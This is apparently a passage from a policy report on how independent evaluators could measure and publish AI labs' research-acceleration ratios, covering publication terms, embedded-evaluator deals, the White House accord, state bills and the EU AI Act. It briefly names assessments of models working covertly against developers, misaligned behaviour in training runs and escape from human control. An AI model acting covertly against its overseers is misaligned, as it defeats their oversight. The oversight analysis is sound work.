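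The company and the evaluator have to settle the terms of publication before the first task, since a company that can still negotiate after seeing its result has something close to a veto. The agreement should list the ratio, its interval and the counts in the table as items that the company can't redact.

### How much a single ratio tells outsiders

An outsider can compare two companies using only their ratios and intervals. The standard error of a company's log uplift follows from the ends of its 95% interval, and the test for a difference follows from the two standard errors:

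$$s = \frac{\ln(\text{upper}/\text{lower})}{3.92}, \qquad z = \frac{\ln U_B - \ln U_A}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}$$

If company A publishes 1.5x (1.30 to 1.73) and company B publishes 2.0x (1.74 to 2.31), then $z$ is about 2.8, well above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. This comparison doesn't require either company to reveal its code, research plans or model names.

If every company's control arm uses the same freely available model, rivals can run that model too and learn something from a company's published ratio. If company A's ratio rose from 1.5x to 2.5x in six months, a rival would know that A had a much stronger internal model, though not how A had built it. A company could ask to publish only a range, such as "between 1.5x and 2x", but ranges are least useful near a threshold. When Anthropic described its speedup as not yet a factor of two, one private indicator stood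 at 1.97x.

Readers given only a ratio also couldn't tell whether the result depended on a few extreme tasks or on how the analysis handled unfinished tasks. An anonymous table with one row per task would be better, because anyone could then rerun the analysis. Each row would give the trial arm, the active time, whether the work passed, and a random code for the participant. Colleagues might be able to identify a participant from unusual times, so the company would need its staff's consent, and it might reasonably insist on rounding the times.

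### The case for secrecy and the case for checking

Anthropic says it keeps much of its safety evidence private because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, likewise recommends using outside assessments "where appropriate" and says they should be "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose".

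Secrets could also leak from an evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed two near-misses of its own. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, trains new staff with mock questioning, and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see what the model produced. The incidents still support a rule that raw data should never leave the company, and a trial would lose very little by following it.

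These reasons are weaker when a company wants to withhold the result itself. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. In a later Reuters story, carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a person familiar with the talks said that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risks. That conflict exists for training methods but not for an uplift ratio, which doesn't describe a method.

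Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, gives a reason for openness besides mistrust of the companies. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), she argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute. She concludes that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment.

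She writes about loss of control, but the same holds for research speed, which also has no agreed measure. Critics of METR's November assessment could test the published benchmark trend but not the redacted evidence.

A common trial would ease the conflict because its method belongs to the evaluator. The evaluator could publish the design, the formula, the analysis program and some retired tasks, so outsiders could criticise the measurement without seeing any company's data. An assessment built around one company's records is harder to open to outside criticism, because explaining the method tends to reveal the records.

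METR proposed its own publication terms on 14 October 2026, in *Our approach to risk assessment*. According to NDTV, it asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to let evaluators be open about limits on their access and about redactions. METR applied the last of these terms in its November review of Anthropic's risk report.

Private interviews would be useful in a trial, since a participant might admit to an outsider, but not to a manager, that they had broken the rules of the control arm. To work for several companies, the terms would also have to hold every company to the same list of categories it may redact. Otherwise, the company with the broadest redaction rights would look best simply because readers saw less of its evidence.

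### The companies' pledges

A common test needs someone who can make companies take it. After Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators with employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September 2026 that his company would do the same. The two companies have approached this differently.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand.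 METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic's scheme has two lower tiers:

- In the lowest, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in this tier.
- In the middle one, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.

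A trial would be of little use as a check on Anthropic if Anthropic had to approve publication of the results, so its evaluator would have to be in one of the top two tiers.

These terms don't require METR to measure acceleration. It could choose to, since research speed affects risk and its team now has better access than most outsiders have ever had. The November estimate of a twofold acceleration came from the earlier, separate arrangement.

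Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison leaves out the feature most important for a common test, which is that a bank can't choose its regulator or turn the examiners away. Anthropic picked METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

It also picked the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for that work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The same rule would make sense for whoever runs a trial, especially since a ranking could affect which company's products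 a consulting firm's clients buy.

OpenAI signed up four organisations for a first phase, which it announced on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers secure on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The assessments themselves are short and specific:

| Assessor | Subject | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months |
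| Transluce | Quality of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training | Six weeks |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is still under discussion | Not given |
| Goodfire | Analysing models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Not given |

None of the four deals with research speed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, argues that the arrangement falls well short of Altman's pledge because the assessors have no access to Slack and can talk only to certain people. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired say the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. Altman pledged continuing access, which pilots of a few weeks or months don't yet provide. However, OpenAI calls this a first phase, and Transluce expects broader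 access in early 2027.

Some of OpenAI's terms would also work well in a trial. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential. OpenAI may ask for redactions, even of evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

The rule about staff is more awkward, because Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. Timed tasks would avoid most of this problem, because the logs would be independent evidence. A staff survey would still face it, and the evaluator needs the survey to check a self-reported figure, so the company would have to agree in advance that survey totals count as data and not as conversations.

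OpenAI's restrictions on unreleased models would be a bigger obstacle. According to thezvi, Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The current-AI arm of a trial would use those models, so under the same rule even the ratio couldn't be published.

After the announcement, OpenAI published data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has changed over time. Such data could help outsiders estimate a company's pace of progress, but they could compare companies only if rivals computed perplexity on the same text.

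### The accord and the laws

Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the end of September, committing their companies to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI understands its commitment as independent assessments of its "safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. On that reading, an auditor would check whether a company's safeguards work, and the company could satisfy the accord without anyone measuring its research speed. The signatories could still agree to take a common test and present it as part of the accord. That would probably be the quickest route to a common test, but any of them could leave.

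State laws could make outside checks compulsory, but the two most relevant measures concern audits rather than measurements. SB 315 in Illinois provides for outside audits of whether large frontier developers follow their own safety frameworks. Such an audit would cover research acceleration only if the developer's framework does. Anthropic's does, so an auditor could ask how the company arrived at its acceleration figure and whether it applied its own definition.

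Companies' frameworks set different speed thresholds, though. OpenAI's April 2025 version defined its critical threshold for self-improvement partly by speed, as a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of its earlier rate. If both companies were moving three times as fast as their baselines, an auditor would find that Anthropic had passed its speed threshold and OpenAI had not. Auditors can confirm in this way that each company has applied its own rule, but they can't compare the companies on a common scale.

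The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct. The bill doesn't mention acceleration, and it wouldn't by itself require any company to commission an audit. It could help a common test indirectly, because standards for auditors' independence could help decide who is fit to run one.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations is in this category. The European Commission can demand documents and information from providers. If those aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend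 to source code. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act applies to any model on the EU market, so American companies can't avoid it without giving up European customers.

The Act has no specific rule on acceleration figures. Its voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign, lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that providers should consider when they look for systemic risks. The Commission could therefore argue that it needs to know how well each provider's model does AI research, and could set the same reference tasks for all of them. METR already gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, so the Office could draw on METR's expertise in such tasks.

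A trial with a company's own staff would be much harder to justify. The Commission's powers concern models that companies have put on the market, while the fastest research probably depends on models that only staff can use. The Commission might obtain a company's existing uplift data by requesting it for the risk assessment of a released model, but it has no evident power to make researchers in San Francisco spend 570 working days on timed tasks. It also has to protect trade secrets in the data it collects, so even after a successful request, the public could still have only the figures that companies choose to publish.
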